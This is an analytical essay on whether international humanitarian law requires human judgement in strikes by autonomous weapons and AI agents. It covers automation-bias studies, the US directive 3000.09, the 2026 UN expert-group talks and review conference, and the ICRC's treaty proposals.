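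Human staff have always filtered evidence, as AI agents can. A general doesn't watch every drone video, and a pilot may rely entirely on a targeting cell. But someone in the cell judged the evidence, and the general can ask that person what he left out and why. An AI agent can produce an answer to the same question, but it may have filtered the evidence without anyone judging it.

With some agents, approval is more than a formality. If the officer can open the original footage and messages, and regularly does, she is more like a prosecutor who reads the whole file. Her record of approvals and rejections then helps show whether her judgement explains the strikes. If she rejects one recommendation in five for good reasons, her judgement is part of why the other four went ahead, but if she has approved 3,000 in a row, it is doubtful that she would have stopped a bad one.

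Davidovic admits there is no public evidence that current battle-management products such as Anduril's Lattice are built around agents of this kind. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a Pentagon unit then announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and wants better testing, safeguards that a language model does not interpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Where people can't exercise real judgement, she calls their involvement "window-dressing" and warns that insisting on it distracts from safeguards that might work.

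### Meaningful human control

People often say that a rubber stamp lacks "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues note that the phrase has no agreed meaning. Roughly, a person has such control if he understands what the weapon will do, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, can influence the outcome and is answerable for it. Requiring such control sets a standard for the quality of human involvement, beyond requiring that a human be involved. It doesn't settle when that involvement must occur, since a commander might meet all these conditions when he activates a munition and limits where and for how long it can strike.

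Hepworth and colleagues think that "control" suggests managing every movement of a machine, which is impractical when one soldier is responsible for many robots. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way many Western armies direct their troops. The commander states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the details.

This is a good description of what a commander of many machines would have to do. But armies can give subordinates such freedom partly because subordinates, unlike munitions, have legal duties of their own. A commander using munitions would have to set constraints that rule out in advance the strikes a good subordinate would refuse to carry out.

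### Whether to drop the requirement or tighten it

The experiments give some support to the view that requiring human approval protects people very little. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed an automated face matcher most when they were most rushed. Following it helped them, because the system was better than they were, but they still did worse than the system would have done alone. A human who adds errors and catches few may do more harm than good, and his approval may also reassure everyone else that somebody has checked.

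But people's performance also depended heavily on the conditions. Cadets who could check the answer on the screen followed wrong advice far less often than participants who had to rely on a fading memory. This favours tightening the requirement, above all by giving reviewers information that the machine did not select and few enough cases to examine it properly. Training probably helps too, though the radiologists' results show that it isn't enough.

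An army could test whether its reviewers were exercising judgement by giving them some recommendations it knew to be wrong, with safeguards to make sure that no strike followed. Airport security services run a similar test when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to see whether staff notice them. If reviewers approved most of the wrong recommendations, the army would know that their approval gave little protection against mistakes.

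Armies buy this software largely for speed, and a stricter requirement for careful review would remove some of that speed. During an attack by forty missiles, there may be no time for such a review. In that case it would be more honest to treat the system as an autonomous weapon, even if a person approves its use of force, and to ask whether that force would be lawful without the approval. Otherwise an army could avoid any restriction on autonomous weapons by adding a person who always approves.

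### A careful release and a rushed approval

Suppose one officer receives a list of 180 targets and approves them all, spending 20 seconds on each. Another spends three hours studying a road that enemy launchers use. She rejects a target profile that could match local lorries, checks that no other traffic is coming, and only then releases a munition that can select its own targets for ten minutes. The first officer approved each target individually but may know almost nothing about any of them. The second thought much harder about who might die, although she made no decision about any particular target.

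The first officer has one advantage if his screen shows live video. He may notice a child beside the target, and even 20 seconds could be enough to stop the strike, while the second officer can't see what arrives after she releases the munition. If his screen shows only a name and a score, he has no such advantage. A brief final look is therefore worth adding to a careful advance judgement when the officer can see the target area, but it is a poor substitute for that judgement.

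Asaro could consistently reject both officers' methods, because the first officer doesn't deliberate and the second doesn't decide on each target. But the comparison makes it harder to believe that deciding on each target is what protects people from arbitrary killing. The second officer's preparation protects the people on the road more than the first officer's approvals protect the people on his list, and it is closer to the feasible verification that Article 57 requires.

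Someone who decides in advance can exercise as little judgement as the man with the list. The second officer might have accepted a target profile that an agent wrote, glanced at a map that the agent chose, and released the munition after 20 seconds. Her single decision could then have led to many strikes.

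## Whether states have accepted a requirement of human judgement

Additional Protocol I assumes that people plan and decide on attacks, but it does not specify how close to the strike their judgement must come. Since the Protocol was adopted in 1977, states could have settled this by agreeing on what the text means, or by acting as though the law required human judgement. They could also write a new rule, which many of them now want.

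### How a requirement could become law

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties on its meaning, and any later practice that shows such an agreement. If all the parties to Additional Protocol I declared that Article 57 requires a person to approve each target, the declaration would carry great weight, even though the article does not say so. A declaration by two-thirds of them would carry much less, because the Convention refers to agreement between the parties, not among a majority of them.

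A rule of customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. Almost all existing autonomous weapons have an operator who can intervene in real time, but states may have reasons other than law for this apparent general practice. A navy, for example, may have a sailor watch a ship's gun only to avoid shooting down its own helicopters. Proof of a custom would have to include states saying, in military manuals, protests or official statements, that the law requires the sailor to be there. Even then, the rule would require a person who can stop the gun, which is different from requiring a person to decide on each shot.

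The states that build these weapons also matter out of proportion to their number. The International Court of Justice said in 1969 that the practice behind a custom should include that of the states whose interests it specially affects. Many lawyers think a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming isn't bound by it.

### What the Martens Clause could add

Article 1 of Additional Protocol I contains a modern version of the Martens Clause. In cases that treaties don't cover, civilians and combatants keep the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. At the least, this stops a state from arguing that autonomous weapons are lawful merely because no treaty mentions them, but it doesn't specify where human involvement is required.

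The clause might also help to interpret an unclear rule. If Article 57 leaves open whether a person must check the target just before the strike, the principles of humanity might favour requiring that check. But they might equally favour using the machine if it would kill fewer civilians than the soldier would.

On the broadest reading of the Martens clause, public conscience is itself a source of law, so widespread revulsion at killing by machine could make such killing unlawful. The International Court of Justice gave this reading little support in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but they found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. The General Assembly had repeatedly condemned these weapons, but many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The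 judges therefore thought the resolutions showed deep concern but did not prove that states regarded nuclear weapons as illegal. Since the clause did not lead the court to find a comprehensive ban even on nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how it could require a person to approve a strike on a tank.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known official phrase comes from the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires weapon designs to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command or operate the weapon when they use force. The 2012 version used the same phrase.

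The directive's wording allows one official to say that only human approval of every strike is appropriate in a city, and another to say that a commander exercises appropriate judgement by picking the area and releasing the munition. An essay in War on the Rocks takes the second view, pointing out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and placing the human's accountable role in authorising force before the weapon is deployed. The wording favours that reading, since "levels" suggests that the amount of judgement varies, and the sentence is about what a design must allow rather than what an operator must do each time.

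The directive is weak evidence of what the United States thinks the law requires, because a government can adopt a policy stricter than the law and change it later. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, and that deadline passed in early September 2026, so the 2023 wording may not last. Congress could make that wording harder to drop. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like.

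### From "essential" to "context-appropriate"

In 2019 the Geneva expert group agreed that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. This wording makes human judgement a means to compliance rather than a requirement in its own right. The group also adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. States can therefore quote "essential" to argue for a human decision on each target, or "various stages" to argue that careful design and planning are enough.

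The group later worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The draft included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was still in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, the chair had asked delegations whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He had to ask because "context-appropriate" doesn't settle the dispute over advance judgement.

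### One clause, two opposite objections

The disagreement became clearest in the group's last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed reversing the word order to "control and human judgment". Under this proposal, people would exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would comply with the law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows that delegations read the proposal very differently.

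Israel's delegate objected to the proviso. He feared that "provided they determine" would require a human determination for each specific use, and he denied that IHL contains such a requirement. He wanted the text to specify the lawful outcome and leave the decision-making process open. In his view, people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning and the decision to activate it. He preferred the new word order because the old one, "human judgment and control", suggested continuous supervision.

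Norway thought the same proviso was too weak because it implied that a determination before activation is always enough. The delegate said that it sometimes is, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan worried that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making a determination in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Both states supported wording based on an Irish proposal, under which people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the weapon operates.

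Singapore objected that this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy, and that an air-defence crew with seconds to act couldn't intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that nobody was asking for constant direct control, and that a state would only need to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon when the law required one. This seems a good answer, and it fits the difference between a shell and a munition that searches for three hours. But it leaves open when the law requires a judgement, so states could accept the Irish wording and still disagree about most real attacks.

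Hardly anyone in this exchange argued that a human must decide on every strike. According to the United Nations transcript, even the ICRC agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack.

### What the September report settled

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. When the chair presented it to diplomats a week later, he said it contained a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate also spoke of the "necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding IHL. Italy said that people may exercise this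 control and judgement directly or indirectly.

States with very different views, including the United States and Russia, have accepted that human judgement is needed in some form. But "needed to uphold compliance" can mean that human judgement is necessary in practice to follow existing rules, rather than that a separate rule requires it.

The report also contains a working definition of the weapons, which excludes those that attack a "specific group of targets". Just before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding of this exclusion. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the targets must be a group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets within a class still falls under the definition. The United States distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way.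 One human choice may therefore cover several strikes without the weapon being classed as autonomous.

Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting its understanding of the text on record. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. She understood "must" in the text to restate duties that each state already has, and added that accepting the text didn't mean acknowledging it as customary law. A customary rule is hard to prove from a text when a state that accepts it makes such a statement at the same meeting.

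The report is also hard to treat as an agreed interpretation of Additional Protocol I. Türkiye, the United States, Israel and India took part without being parties to the Protocol, and many parties to the Protocol don't belong to the weapons convention under which the group meets. A court could still cite the report as evidence of how governments understand their duties, but the report supports requiring human judgement of some kind, not requiring it at each strike.

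Reaching this consensus required concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down". The chair had removed a paragraph under which states would not make or acquire weapons that can't comply with IHL. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Panama regretted losing measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, which might have given commanders practical guidance.

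### The review conference of November 2026

In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority but can't impose new rules on states that way. The 128 parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

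Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. Early on 21 November the conference agreed to less than the seven states had proposed. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

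The conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", as its president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The instrument's subject, how existing law applies, also suits opponents of a treaty, because such an instrument doesn't have to contain any new rule.

Russia argues against new rules on the grounds that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that these weapons could reduce the harm war does. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said each state should choose its forms and methods. A requirement of human control rules out very little if each state can choose what it involves.

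The United States was less dismissive in September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with legal and technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, because the technology was changing so fast. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a Guardian account in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the November talks but said the Americans had tried to reach consensus.

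States that agree existing law is sufficient may still disagree about what it requires. One state might think a new treaty is unnecessary because the law already requires a person to judge each attack, while another might think the law doesn't require this and shouldn't. Israel's statements put it in the second group, but a state that says only that IHL is sufficient could belong to either.

Supporters of a treaty mostly argue that the law is uncertain and that the need for rules is urgent. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and the argument over "provided they determine" supports that warning. Panama stressed that human control makes it possible to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted rules before armies come to depend on the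 weapons. A state could accept any of these reasons without believing that current law already requires a human decision.

### What the ICRC wants a treaty to contain

The ICRC proposes one ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and another on autonomous weapons that target people. Its suggested wording for the second ban, in the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would forbid weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of persons, as well as any target profile that represents a person. The quoted phrase echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines.

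All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only within limits on time, area and scale. People would have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off, or the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

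These rules would prohibit a great deal, but they don't include Asaro's duty:

| Use of an autonomous weapon | ICRC's proposal | Asaro's duty |
|---|---|---|
| It searches an empty desert for tanks for ten minutes while an officer can call it off | Allowed | Forbidden |
| It searches for rocket launchers in a district where families live | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| It picks out soldiers in a trench | Forbidden | Forbidden |
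| It finds and destroys an unoccupied warehouse that the enemy uses as a depot | Forbidden, because a warehouse isn't military by nature | Perhaps allowed, because the duty concerns lethal force |

In the desert case, the ICRC's proposal would allow an officer to watch as the munition found a tank and killed its crew, even though nobody had decided to attack that tank in particular. Asaro would call this a machine initiating lethal force, which is the main difference between the two positions. The ICRC's limits can also be stricter than his, as in the warehouse case, because they protect civilians from mistakes about objects whether or not anyone intends to kill.

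The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is weakest for tank crews, who die whether the target profile describes a soldier or his vehicle. Attacks on people are riskier because a person's status can change faster than a tank's, but this does not entitle the crew to a human decision.

### What support for a new treaty implies

States often put existing law into a new treaty to make it clearer or easier to enforce. In the 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, they *confirmed* that genocide was a crime under international law. Asaro wants a ban partly to clarify and codify a requirement of human judgement that he thinks is already implicit in the law. Campaigning for a treaty therefore doesn't imply that the law lacks this requirement, though an opponent of Asaro might argue otherwise. A state that voted for the October resolution may believe that the law already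 requires human judgement, that it doesn't, or that it is too vague to tell.

Some treaty proposals imply a view of what existing law already prohibits. The ICRC proposes banning the use of autonomous weapons to target people and limiting their other targets to objects that are military by nature. It describes these rules as "additional and complementary to existing IHL" and wants them in the text so that the treaty doesn't merely restate the law. It therefore can't consistently treat every use outside those limits as already illegal, though it can say that many such uses would break the present rules on distinction or precautions. The ICRC thinks its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, however, largely follows from the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons.

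A state's opposition to a treaty also proves little about what it thinks the law requires. It may refuse because it thinks the law already contains the duty, because it wants to preserve its freedom to act, or because it expects its enemies to violate the treaty. The failure in November to agree on negotiations therefore did not make autonomous weapons any more lawful. A treaty would bind only the states that join it, and the others would still have to work out what Article 57 and customary law require of them.
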